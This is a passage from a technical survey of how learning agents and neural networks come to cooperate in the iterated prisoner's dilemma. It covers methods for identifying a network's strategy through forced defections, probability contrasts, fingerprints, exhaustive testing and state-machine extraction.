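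If two players each cooperate half the time whatever happens, with b = 2 and c = 1, the ordinary term is −0.5 for both p and q. On its own, this term reduces cooperation and leaves r at zero. The additional term is +2η for p and −2η for q. With η = 0.5, the total gradient is +0.5 for p and −1.5 for q, so both players move towards tit-for-tat from the first step.

Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of opponent-aware learners learned tit-for-tat and cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while pairs of ordinary gradient learners did not. Each player still maximised only its own payoff, and the pressure to reciprocate came from the update's assumption that the partner learns by gradient ascent. In its exact form, the update also needed the partner's payoff function and parameters.

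*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for second derivatives. It treats many successive games as one long training episode, during which the partner keeps learning. A sequence model, a network that reads a long history of play, can then learn from its own returns that some ways of playing change the partner for the better. The update no longer includes a formula for the partner's learning, but the experimenter still has to set up the episodes so that the learner experiences it.

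In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) fitted differentiable models to the other players' public behaviour. The learner used these models to calculate how its actions and its ratings of others would eventually affect its reward. It reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, while four standard methods ended up giving the same response to everyone. However, the other players followed fixed rules that already rewarded a good reputation, rather than learning themselves. The learner learned to respond well to an existing system of reciprocity, which worked mostly through third parties, so the result doesn't show that reciprocity can arise between two learners.

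### Inferring the partner within an episode

A network with memory can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights. If a player meets each of the two partners in the first table half the time, always cooperating averages 0.62 a round and always defecting averages 0.65. A player that identifies its partner early and chooses accordingly can approach 0.87. If there were only one kind of partner, identifying it would not improve the average.

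Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, apply this idea to sequence models. They trained the models by ordinary reinforcement learning against a diverse set of partners. The models learned to infer a good response to each partner from its play within the episode, which worked like a fast learning algorithm. The method requires neither an assumed learning rule for the partner nor a strict division between fast learners and players that observe and shape that learning. Earlier learning-aware methods, they point out, relied on one or the other.

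This kind of adaptation can create the condition for cooperation. If a network's later moves depend on how its partner has played, then from the partner's side the network has an r′ above zero, and cooperating with it may increase the partner's reward. But a good response to an unconditional cooperator may be to exploit it rather than reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues conclude that training sequence models by ordinary reinforcement learning with a variety of partners is a scalable route to cooperation. Of the approaches described here, theirs comes closest to learning reciprocity from payoff without a special update. The result still depends partly on the variety of partners, which the experimenter chooses. Training the same model without the reciprocal partners would show how much of its cooperation depends on them.

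### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, build the reciprocal response in more explicitly. Their player never observes its partner's reward. It estimates that reward by putting its own value function in the partner's place. Let Q(a, a′) be the player's estimated value when it makes move a and its partner makes move a′, and let g(a) be the partner's predicted response to a. The cooperative version of the player chooses moves by

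Q(a, a′) + k · Q(g(a), a),

where k is a weight that the experimenter sets. The second term is the value the player would expect if it were in the partner's position. A defecting version subtracts this term instead of adding it.

The payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma are 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. In the current round, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. Considering that round alone, the cooperative version therefore prefers to cooperate when k is greater than 1/3. This threshold is again c/b, but the experimenter sets k, whereas r′ is a property of the partner. The cooperative version is similar to always-cooperate, and other players can exploit it in the same way. Against a learner trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reward-based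 method, it averaged 0.7 and the PPO learner averaged 3.7.

To prevent this, Morri and colleagues added a switch between the two versions. The player keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of the value it expected from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the player defects for a fixed number of rounds, K, then resets the total to zero and returns to cooperation. If it takes m defections to trigger the switch, a partner that always defects averages (4m + K)/(m + K) per round, which is less than the 3 it would get from cooperation whenever K is greater than m/2. Even a fairly short punishment can therefore make constant defection worse for the partner than cooperation.

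Two PPO learners earned a combined 2 points a round, the result of mutual defection. Replacing one of them with the switching player raised the total to 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the switching player had learned its two versions in advance or learned them during the same games.

The benefit was less clear in a grid game where players collect apples and have to clean a river to keep the apples growing. Over five runs, the combined reward averaged 18 with the purely cooperative version, 16 with the switching version and 14 for two PPO learners. The spreads overlapped, so these averages don't establish a reliable ranking. Players in this game also gain from dividing the work, and punishing a partner may interrupt that.

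Morri and colleagues designed both their player's concern for its partner's reward and its rule for retaliating, so its reciprocity didn't come from payoff. The PPO learner, by contrast, learned to cooperate from its own payoff, because its partner had become responsive enough to make cooperation worthwhile. According to the first formula in this section, that payoff provides no incentive to reciprocate, so the learner's cooperation may be unconditional.

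## Identifying the strategy from the network's play

The most common error in this kind of work is to call two networks reciprocators because they always cooperate with each other. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim and win-stay-lose-shift all do this if nobody makes a mistake. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, make the same point about ten-round games between language models, and add that no method can distinguish such strategies on that evidence. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to make something other than mutual cooperation happen in the game.

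### Forcing a defection

The quickest way to identify the strategy is to let two copies of the network cooperate for a few rounds, change one copy's move from cooperate (C) to defect (D) in a single round, and then let both choose their own moves again. In each pair in the table, the first move belongs to the copy that was forced to defect.

| Strategy | Forced round | 1 round later | 2 later | 3 later | 4 later |
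|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC |
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Grim | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC |

One round after the forced defection, grim and win-stay, lose-shift still look alike, since both copies defect. The next round separates them.

In the table, the first copy receives the forced D as its own last move. The recurrent version of win-stay, lose-shift described earlier still holds the C it chose, so it recovers in three rounds instead of two.

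Many experimenters use a scripted partner instead of a copy. With a scripted partner, a single defection doesn't distinguish grim from win-stay, lose-shift. If the partner defects once and then always cooperates, both strategies defect for the rest of the game, since win-stay, lose-shift repeats any move that earns it 5. To tell them apart, the partner must defect again while the network is defecting, as in the script C, C, D, C, D, C. In rounds 4 to 6 of this script, always-cooperate plays CCC, tit-for-tat plays DCD, grim plays DDD, and win-stay, lose-shift plays DDC.

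Tit-for-two-tats also answers CCC, because the script never contains two defections in a row, so a network that looks like an unconditional cooperator should also be tested with two consecutive defections. A single trial may also misidentify a generous strategy, because the network may happen to forgive on that trial. The sigmoid unit with a weight of 3 and a bias of 2, for instance, forgives 27% of defections. Estimating that figure to within five percentage points from the unit's moves would take about 300 trials. This is usually unnecessary, because the network computes the probability before it draws a move, and the experimenter can read the 0.27 from the output after a single trial.

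### Four probabilities and three contrasts

A forced defection tests a handful of histories. For a network that responds only to the last round, the four memory-one probabilities are a complete description apart from the first move, but it's hard to see from them how far the network responds to its partner. Han and colleagues split them into a base level and three contrasts. Written out with the player's own move first, these are

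base level = (p_CC + p_CD + p_DC + p_DD) / 4
reciprocity = (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD) / 2
persistence = (p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) / 2
matching = (p_CC + p_DD − p_CD − p_DC) / 2.

Reciprocity is how much more the network cooperates after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, averaged over the network's own two possible previous moves. For a reactive strategy, it equals r. Persistence is the network's tendency to repeat its own last move. Matching is how much more the network cooperates after both players made the same move than after they made different moves.

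| Strategy | Base level | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim | ¼ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Repeat own last move | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained memory-one strategy | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last row shows the strategy Harper and colleagues trained against their tournament pool. Its probabilities are 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12. Its own last move affects its next choice almost four times as much as its partner's last move does, which the label "conditional cooperator" alone would not convey.

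The split loses no information. For example, the chance of cooperating after CC is the base level plus half the sum of the three contrasts, which for grim is ¼ + ¾ = 1. A single threshold unit can't play win-stay, lose-shift, but it can play grim, which also scores above zero on matching. A matching score above zero therefore doesn't show that a network is using a hidden layer. If the experimenter calculates the same contrast from the log odds of cooperating instead of the probabilities, a single sigmoid unit that reads the two last moves always scores zero.

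### A misleading shortcut

Han and colleagues warn against measuring reciprocity by p_CD − p_DC, which they say is a frequent mistake in the literature. The idea has some appeal. A reciprocator should cooperate less after its partner has exploited it (CD) than after it has exploited its partner (DC), so a negative difference would seem to indicate reciprocity and a positive one its opposite. But subtracting the formulas above gives

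p_CD − p_DC = persistence − reciprocity,

so the measure mixes two different things. Take a player with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 after CC, CD, DC and DD. Whatever it did itself, it is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner's C, so its reciprocity is 0.3. Its persistence is 0.5. The shortcut gives +0.2, and the player looks as if it rewards defection. Grim scores 0 on the shortcut, the same as always-cooperate.

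In 2026, Han and colleagues tested five commercial language models by having each play ten-round games against itself. With the proper contrasts, they found that persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five. The difference ranged from about 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.84 for Qwen3. Reciprocity was negative in Qwen3 and positive in the other four models.

Some of that persistence may come from combining different kinds of player. Each player was told it was either cooperative or selfish, and the contrasts combine games with both instructions. Oddly, Qwen3 cooperated in 7% of rounds when told it was cooperative and in 80% when told it was selfish. Two memoryless players with those rates, analysed together, would show a persistence of 0.54, because the last move helps identify the player. Calculating the contrasts separately for each instruction would remove this effect. For small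 networks, the contrasts should likewise be calculated for one network at a time, not for a whole evolved population.

### Estimating the probabilities from play

An experimenter who can't set the network's inputs directly has to estimate the probabilities from counts. The estimate of p_CD is the share of rounds following CD in which the network cooperated. Two copies of the network may never produce CD when they play each other, so the usual partner is one that cooperates at random half the time. When tit-for-tat plays this partner, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of rounds. When grim plays it, CD occurs exactly once per game, when the partner first defects, so observing grim's response 100 times requires 100 games.

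The rarest outcome limits how precisely a contrast can be estimated. With 100 observations of each outcome, the contrast's standard error is at most 0.05. If one outcome occurs only four times, it alone can raise the standard error to at least 0.125, however often the others occur. Han and colleagues excluded any combination of model, language and payoff scale in which some outcome occurred fewer than 30 times.

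A larger difficulty is that the network may remember more than one round. Tit-for-two-tats ignores its own moves, but against the random partner its measured probabilities are 1, ⅔, 1 and 0, which give a reciprocity of ⅔, a persistence of ⅓ and a matching of −⅓. The persistence is spurious. It appears because tit-for-two-tats defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row, so its own last move carries information about the partner's earlier moves. The values also depend on the partner. If the partner cooperates 90% of the time, the same strategy's measured reciprocity falls to 0.55 and its persistence rises to 0.45.

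An experimenter can check for longer memory by splitting the counts by what happened one round earlier. If the chance of cooperating after CD changes with the round before it, the strategy depends on more than the last round, and the four probabilities are only averages over that earlier history. A simpler check is to repeat the estimate with two or three different random partners, since a memory-one strategy gives the same four probabilities against all of them, apart from sampling error.

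### Fingerprints

*Fingerprinting* (Ashlock and Kim, 2008) describes a method that doesn't depend on how a player works inside or how much it remembers. The player plays a long game against a noisy version of tit-for-tat, which in each round cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y, and otherwise copies the player's last move. The player's fingerprint is its average payoff as a function of x and y.

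Always-defect and always-cooperate have the simplest fingerprints to calculate with the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs. Against always-defect, the probe has only defections to copy, so it cooperates only at random, with probability x. Always-defect then gets 5 with probability x and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4x. Against always-cooperate, the probe defects only at random, with probability y, so always-cooperate gets 3 with probability 1 − y and 0 otherwise, an average of 3 − 3y.

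Tit-for-tat takes more work. Let s be the long-run frequency with which the probe cooperates. Tit-for-tat copies the probe, so it cooperates equally often, and the probe's rule gives s = x + (1 − x − y)s. This means that s = x/(x + y). The average payoff also depends on how often the two players' moves coincide. Tit-for-tat's current move is the probe's move from one round ago, while the probe's current move is either random or a copy of its own move from two rounds ago, passed back by tit-for-tat. The probe's moves in odd and even rounds therefore form two separate chains that don't affect each other, and in the long run the two players' moves in any one round are independent. The average payoff is then

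3s² + 5s(1 − s) + (1 − s)² = (3x² + 5xy + y²) / (x + y)².

For win-stay, lose-shift, the same kind of calculation shows that CC, CD, DC and DD occur in the proportions x/y : 1 : (1 − y)/(1 − x) : 1, which determine its average payoff.

| Strategy | x = 0.1, y = 0.1 | x = 0.2, y = 0.1 | x = 0.1, y = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1.40 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Always-cooperate | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.40 |
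| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.56 | 1.89 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 | 2.46 | 2.05 |

Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift both average 2.25 whenever x equals y, so a test at one noise setting could easily miss the difference between them. A fingerprint therefore covers the whole range of x and y. An experimenter can compare two networks by measuring both at the same grid of points and averaging the gaps between their scores.

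Ashlock and Kim proved that the fingerprint of any finite-state machine is a ratio of two polynomials in x and y. This is because the machine and the probe have a finite number of combined states, whose long-run frequencies solve a set of linear equations. The majority rule has to keep an unlimited count, and its fingerprint isn't such a ratio. But this difference is a property of the exact formulas, so we can't detect it from a finite number of measured scores.

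They also used fingerprints to compare evolved players of three kinds: feedforward networks, lookup tables and finite-state machines. The distribution of evolved strategies differed radically among the three. The networks and tables could express exactly the same strategies, and the machines could express all of those and more. The difference between networks and tables must therefore come from which strategies evolution started with or could easily reach, as with the effect of encoding on cooperation. A list of reference strategies taken from evolved tables may therefore describe evolved networks badly.

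### What fingerprints can't separate

Fingerprints cannot distinguish grim from always-defect when y is above 0. The probe eventually defects at random, and grim defects from then on, so grim's long-run average is 1 + 4x, the same as always-defect's. Yet grim, unlike always-defect, would cooperate forever with a partner that never defected.

Tsang (2010), in *The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model*, traces such problems to the long-run average, which gives no weight to any particular round, so a player could do anything for the first million rounds without changing its fingerprint. He replaces the average with a weighted sum over games of every length, and records the probability of each final pair of moves instead of the payoff. If a game of n rounds has weight 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, the first round counts for 10% of the total. Grim cooperates in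 that round and always-defect doesn't, so their fingerprints differ.

Recording moves also helps distinguish patterns of play with the same average score. For example, a player that alternates between exploiting its partner and being exploited averages 2.5 points a round, and so does a player that cooperates with its partner in three quarters of rounds and mutually defects in the rest.

The probe still misses some differences between players because it responds only to the last move. It can't distinguish between certain histories that contain the same pairs of moves in a different order. Tsang proved that two players have the same fingerprint under such a probe exactly when they give the same total probability to each group of histories that the probe can't distinguish. He also showed that players who respond identically for many moves have nearly identical fingerprints. With the weights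 above, two players that first differ after 50 moves have fingerprints that differ by at most about 0.005 in any entry, which an experimenter would probably dismiss as sampling error.

### Testing every partner sequence

A small deterministic network allows a more thorough test. Its moves depend only on the partner's, so the experimenter can feed it every possible sequence of partner moves up to some length and record its responses. There are 1,024 sequences of ten moves and about a million of twenty. Many share a beginning, which the program can avoid recomputing by saving the network's hidden values at every branching point. Testing every sequence of up to twenty moves then takes about 2.1 million steps, which a network of a few units can complete in seconds or minutes.

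If the network chooses its moves at random and receives them as inputs, the test histories have to vary its moves as well as its opponent's. Each round then has four possible outcomes instead of two, so a million histories cover only ten rounds. The experimenter can still read a probability from the network's output after each history.

Exhaustive testing finds rare conditions that random play tends to miss. For example, a network with a ten-move handshake cooperates after only one of the 1,024 possible openings. A random partner would need more than 700 games for an even chance of playing that opening, whereas an exhaustive test always includes it.

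This test can miss behavior that depends on sequences longer than the chosen length. Suppose a network plays tit-for-tat until its partner has defected four times in a row, and then defects forever. It responds exactly as tit-for-tat would to all 8 sequences of three moves and all 16 sequences of four. Of the 32 sequences of five moves, the two differ only on DDDDC, where tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after the final C and the network doesn't. An experimenter who tested only up to three moves would find a perfect match with tit-for-tat, but the network would keep defecting against a partner that defected repeatedly and then began to cooperate.

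### Memory depth

How many past rounds the test must cover depends on how many the strategy uses. Gaffney, Harper and Knight (2019), in *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, define a strategy's memory depth as the smallest number of past rounds, including its own moves, needed to determine its next move. Tit-for-tat has a depth of 1 and tit-for-two-tats a depth of 2. A strategy that follows the majority of its partner's past moves has an infinite depth, because the partner's first move can still decide the majority however long the game has run.

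The number of states in a machine is a poor guide to its memory depth. Gaffney and colleagues give an example with only two states and infinite depth. The machine always cooperates in state 1 and copies the partner's last move in state 2, and it switches states every time the partner cooperates. If it starts in state 1, it forgives a defection when the partner has cooperated an even number of times so far, such as 100, and retaliates when the number is odd, such as 101. Both states produce cooperation during a run of mutual cooperation, so the recent moves don't show which state the machine is in.

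Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time, this machine's four measured probabilities are 1, ⅔, 1 and 0. Tit-for-two-tats has exactly the same values, so the contrasts can't distinguish a strategy that remembers two rounds from one that needs to remember the whole game. Exhaustive testing distinguishes them after two moves, because the machine retaliates when the partner plays C and then D, while tit-for-two-tats doesn't.

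Strong players often have large memory depths. Harper and colleagues list depths of 5 for Resurrection, 9 for Predator and 12 for Once Bitten in their tournament, and infinite depth for many others, including Prober and the handshake player TF1.

An experimenter can find a lower limit for a network's memory depth by holding the last k rounds fixed, varying the earlier rounds, and checking whether the next move ever changes. If it does, the depth is greater than k. If it doesn't, the depth may be k or less, or the tests may have missed the histories that would change the move.

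If the state machine is known, its memory depth can be calculated without testing every sequence of play. Gaffney and colleagues found that if a machine with S states has a finite memory depth, the depth is at most about S². For 15 states that is about 225 rounds, which is far too many to test every sequence, so their algorithm follows pairs of states. For every two states that would respond differently to the partner's next move, it looks for the longest record of play that both states could have produced. If that record can repeat indefinitely, as mutual cooperation does in the two-state example, the depth is infinite.

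A finite test can show that a network plays a particular strategy if both are finite-state machines. If they have m and n states and respond identically to every sequence of m + n − 1 partner moves, they will respond identically to longer sequences too. This is because adding a move to the sequences either distinguishes states that shorter sequences couldn't, or shows that longer sequences won't distinguish any more, and there are only m + n states to distinguish. Two machines with four states each therefore need sequences of seven moves, of which there are 128. But the number of states in a trained network isn't known in advance, and its recurrent units may gradually lose information about earlier moves, so an exhaustive test shows only how the network behaves up to the length tested.

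### What a label leaves out

If we name a network after the strategy it most resembles in any of these tests, the name depends on the list of candidate strategies. Harper's trained memory-one strategy is closest to grim, measured by the straight-line distance between their four cooperation probabilities. Removing grim from the candidates leaves always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, and the closest match is then win-stay, lose-shift. Win-stay, lose-shift differs from grim by cooperating after mutual defection, which Harper's strategy does only 12% of the time.

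Han and colleagues used those four candidates and recorded how they assigned each label. They first checked whether a player's ten moves matched any of the four rules exactly. If none matched, a recurrent network chose the label. They had trained this network on artificial games in which players followed one of the four rules, and it identified the right rule 98.5% of the time on new games with the same error rates. In the language models' games, about 95% of the players labelled tit-for-tat and about 97% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift had made moves that matched none of the four rules exactly.

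The high accuracy is consistent with the poor fit because the classifier was accurate when one of its four rules was correct, but had no output for "none of these." Han and colleagues therefore take a label to mean that a player's strategy resembles that rule. Anyone using a classifier on evolved networks should report how many moves break the assigned rule, and include some players in the validation whose strategies aren't on the list.

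A network can match a strategy well and still differ from it in ways that matter. McNally and colleagues, for example, grouped with tit-for-tat both networks that wait for two defections before retaliating and networks that retaliate twice for one. A defector that alternates between D and C would exploit the first kind and do badly against the second. Reporting that a network "matches tit-for-tat on all partner sequences up to length ten, except those with two defections in a row" would be more useful than reporting the label alone.

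### Responses that training never shaped

Most of the histories that exhaustive testing covers may never have come up in training. The tests show how the network would respond to those histories, but the responses, like the unused letters in Axelrod's strings, aren't evidence of what selection favoured.

A network uses the same weights to produce every response, so, unlike with a lookup table, training on some histories also changes the responses to histories that never occurred. The single sigmoid unit is an extreme case, because its probabilities of cooperating after the other three outcomes determine its probability of cooperating after DD. If only those three outcomes occurred in training, the unit might still defect after every DD. An experimenter could mistake this for a learned refusal to forgive, when it results from having only one unit.

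Recording how often each history occurred during training lets the experimenter report responses to histories that occurred separately from responses to those that did not. For the latter, it helps to train the same network several times from different random weights. If the response to DD varies between runs while the response to CC stays the same, training probably did not determine the response to DD. If the response to DD is the same in every run, the cause could be the architecture or the constraints imposed by the other responses. To find out, the experimenter can add occasional errors to the training games so that DD occurs. If the network still defects after DD when forgiving would have earned a higher payoff, it is more likely to be unable to express forgiveness, or to have become stuck before finding it.

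A probe that runs longer than the training matches can also give a network inputs outside its training range. In a probe of 1,000 rounds, Harper's feedforward networks would receive round numbers and running counts several times larger than any in their 200-round tournament matches. A sudden change of behaviour in round 400 might be a response to those inputs more than to the partner.

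## Reading and repairing the strategy in the weights

Testing a network's play against any number of partner sequences can't show what it would do after longer ones, or which weights produce its behaviour. Examining the hidden units can help with both. A recurrent network's next move depends on the past only through the current values of these units, so anyone who knows which values can occur, and how each partner move changes them, knows the whole strategy.

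### From hidden values to a state machine

In the two-unit network for tit-for-two-tats described earlier, unit 1 is 1 when the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise. Unit 2 holds unit 1's value from the previous round, and the network defects when the two add up to more than 1½. We can find every pair of hidden values the network reaches by starting from (0, 0) and trying both C and D from each pair until no new ones appear, which gives only four pairs.

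| Hidden values | Network's move | Values after partner's C | Values after partner's D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | C | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | C | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | C | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | D | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

This is already a state machine, but it may contain duplicate states. We can find them by grouping the states by the move they produce, then splitting any group whose members lead to different groups after the same partner move, and repeating until no group splits. State (1, 1) starts in its own group because it is the only one that defects. Among the cooperating states, only (1, 0) leads to (1, 1) after a D, so it splits from the other two. States (0, 0) and (0, 1) stay together because each partner move takes both to the same next state.

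The machine has three states: no recent defection, one defection, and two or more in a row. Each D moves it to the next state until it reaches the last, and a C returns it to the first from any state.

The one-unit network for the same strategy is harder to read. Its value is h = ReLU(½h′ − x), and it defects when h is above 1.25. During a run of defections, h rises through 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2 without repeating. But every value from 1.5 up makes the network defect, falls to 0 after a C and stays above 1.5 after a D, so these values form a single state and the machine again has three states.

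A program needs a rule for grouping such values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe an older method by Omlin and Giles, which divides each unit's range into equal intervals and treats each box this creates as a state. The first hidden value that falls in a box determines the box's move. If we divide the range from 0 to 2 in half, 1 and 1.5 fall in the same box. The network reaches 1 first and cooperates there, so the extracted machine always cooperates. Three intervals give the correct machine, and eight give the same machine with one duplicate state, which the grouping procedure removes. The experimenter doesn't know in advance how many intervals to use, and just two for each of 32 units allow over four billion boxes.

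Some networks don't reduce to a small machine, no matter how one groups the values. If a network responds to a single defection by defecting for 40 rounds and then cooperating again, its machine needs at least 41 states to count the rounds. If the output is a probability, the experimenter also has to decide how close two probabilities must be to count as the same response.

### Building the machine from queries

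Weiss and colleagues avoid fixing the intervals in advance by using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns a state machine from two kinds of query. The experimenter answers a membership query by running the network on one sequence and reporting its response. Answering an equivalence query requires checking whether a proposed machine matches the network on all sequences and, if it doesn't, giving a sequence on which they differ.

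For tit-for-two-tats, L* first compares the network's moves at the start, after the opponent plays C, and after the opponent plays D. The network plays C in all three cases, so L* proposes a machine that always cooperates. The equivalence check returns the counterexample DD. L* then adds a column for the network's move after one more D.

| Partner's moves so far | Next move | Next move after one further D |
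|---|---|---|
| None | C | C |
| C | C | C |
| D | C | D |
| DC | C | C |
| DD | D | D |
| DDC | C | C |
| DDD | D | D |

Histories with the same two entries count as the same state. This gives three states and a correct machine. Filling in the table takes only 11 different sequences.

Without the counterexample, L* would have stopped at always-cooperate. Membership queries alone can settle equivalence only if the experimenter knows a limit on the network's number of states, in which case the finite test from the previous section is enough. For the general case, Weiss and colleagues use an approximate check. They build a second, rough machine by dividing the hidden values into a few regions, and compare it with the machine that L* produces. Where the two disagree, they run the network to see which is wrong. If it is the L* machine, they have a counterexample, and if it is the rough machine,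 they split one of its regions and compare again. The process stops when the two machines agree, but they stress that this doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. One of their extractions stopped too early, at a two-state machine that fitted its network poorly.

Their networks classified strings of symbols rather than playing games, but the problem is the same if we treat cooperating as accepting a string. The method recovered seven standard small languages in under two seconds each. It also recovered the exact target machine in 36 of 54 further experiments with random machines. On networks trained on ten-state machines, the equal-interval method ran for 1,000 seconds without finishing and often produced over 60,000 states.

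The most useful result for game-playing networks comes from a network that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly, but their extraction method soon found that it accepted a string with no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. A strategy network could likewise match tit-for-tat in every recorded game and still misplay a sequence that neither training nor a random partner produced. What the email network had learned was also too irregular for extraction to work well. The extracted machine grew to 134 states and still did little better than chance on the training strings.

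### Plotting a graded memory

A plot can be easier to read than a machine when a network has one or two units whose values change gradually. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) developed such plots for networks they trained to predict the choices of individual animals and people. For a network with one unit, the horizontal axis is L, the log odds of choosing one of two options, and the vertical axis is the change in L from one trial to the next. Each combination of choice and reward has its own curve.

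The same plot works for a repeated game if L is the log odds of cooperating and each partner move has its own curve. Suppose a network halves L every round, then adds 2 if the partner cooperated or subtracts 2 if the partner defected. The change in L is 2 − L/2 after cooperation and −2 − L/2 after defection, which gives two parallel falling lines. L stops changing where a line crosses zero. If the partner always cooperates, this happens at L = 4, where the network cooperates 98% of the time. If the partner always defects, it happens at L = −4, where the network cooperates 2% of the time. From L = 4, one defection lowers the chance of cooperating to 50%, and a second lowers it to 12%.

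The slope of the lines shows how long the memory lasts. In a network that reads only the last move, such as tit-for-tat, the new L doesn't depend on the old one, so both lines have a slope of −1. If L added up all past moves, the slope would be 0. In the grim network from the first section, the curve for C instead crosses zero at three points, about 3.8, 0 and about −3.8. The two outer crossings are stable, so a cooperating partner keeps the network at whichever of them it has reached. The curve for D crosses zero only near −4, so a defection always sends the network to the uncooperative side.

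Ji-An and colleagues used six tasks in which subjects learned which options gave the most reward. None was a social dilemma. In the animal tasks, networks with one to four units predicted choices as well as larger networks did, and better than classical models with the same number of changing variables. The networks that best fit human choices had 5 to 20 units. For simulated subjects with known rules, the best network had as many units as the rule had variables. The networks needed a lot of data to beat the classical models, between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal. In one task, training them to match a larger network fitted to many animals reduced this to 350 trials.

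An artificial player can supply as many rounds as an experimenter wants, so one could fit a tiny network to the play of a larger one and see how many units it needs to predict the larger network's moves. But even if two units can predict every move, the larger network might not store the same two quantities.

### Testing an explanation by changing the weights

The two tit-for-two-tats networks show why predicting play isn't enough. The same three-state machine predicts every move of both, but lowering each network's threshold to ½, so that one defection triggers retaliation, gives them different strategies. The one-unit network's value returns to 0 as soon as the partner cooperates, so it plays tit-for-tat. In the two-unit network, unit 2 holds the defection for another round, so the network retaliates twice.

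A claim about how a network works therefore needs its own test, in which the experimenter predicts the effect of a change inside the network and then makes the change. Suppose the claim is that unit 2 records the partner's defection from the round before last. Two predictions that follow from this claim are correct. Setting unit 2 to 1 makes the network defect after the partner plays C and then D, when it would otherwise cooperate. Setting the recurrent weight to 0 makes the network always cooperate, because unit 1 alone never exceeds the threshold.

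A specific change of strategy after deleting a unit is much stronger evidence of the unit's role than a drop in score, since damage in many places would lower the score. The evidence is stronger still if equally large changes elsewhere in the network don't have the same effect. Deletion can also miss a unit that matters. If two units store the same record and either is sufficient, deleting only one of them changes nothing.

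### A language model that reads a network's program

In a preprint from November 2026, Crayton tested whether a language model could recover a strategy from a list of a network's weights without running the network. The model was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mid-sized open model, which had no tools and one reply per question. The compiled recurrent networks described earlier suit this test because their strategies are known. Each compiled network has 96 input weights, 1,024 recurrent weights, 64 output weights and 34 biases. Crayton also used disguised copies of these networks, and networks trained by gradient descent to imitate the same kind of machine.

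In one task, the model had to give the network's move after the empty history and after every sequence of one to three partner moves, 15 histories in all. It got all 15 right in 34 of 36 replies. Random guessing would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 tries. Both failures involved the same network, and in both the model listed the right moves shifted by one position. The model named the strategy correctly in only 30 of 36 answers, which suggests that it was following the network's computation and not just recognising a familiar strategy.

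The model also had to recover the whole state machine. Crayton compared each machine it gave with the network on every partner sequence up to length ten. The model succeeded in 62 of 66 replies, and 61 of those 62 machines were identical to the target apart from state numbering. In one of the failures, it gave a machine with 36 states for a network that needed two.

Disguising the networks made no measurable difference. On the six machines available in all three versions, the model succeeded in 16 of 18 replies for compiled networks and in all 18 for disguised and trained ones. If the model had relied on recognising the compiler's layout, it should have done worse on the disguised networks. The trained networks are the closest to those that evolve or learn in games, but they are an easy case. They learned by imitating a small machine, and Crayton kept only those that matched it exactly, which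 excluded the two largest machines. A network trained on payoff may not correspond to any small machine.

Crayton also measured how well a simple search could recover the machines by testing the network's play. The search was given the number of states and adjusted a candidate machine to fit the responses. It recovered 5 of 8 machines with 16 probes, 6 with 64, and all 8 with 256. Crayton treats this as a minimum for what such testing can achieve, because L* is a stronger method if an equivalence check is available. Anyone who can run networks this small has little practical need for a language model to read their weights, but the result is interesting because the model succeeded without running them.

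### Writing the best strategy for a known pool

In another task, Crayton gave the model a game and a pool of opponents, described in English with their probabilities, and asked for the best strategy. To score the answers, Crayton calculated the best possible payoff exactly. The calculation tracks which opponents are still consistent with the moves so far and what state each would be in. There are finitely many such situations, so the repeated updating that García and van Veelen used to test for equilibria also finds the best move in each situation.

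For example, suppose half the opponents play tit-for-tat and half always defect. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the chance of another round is 0.9, and the averages weight each round by its chance of being played.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.200 |
| Always-cooperate | 3.00 | 0.00 | 1.500 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 0.90 | 1.950 |
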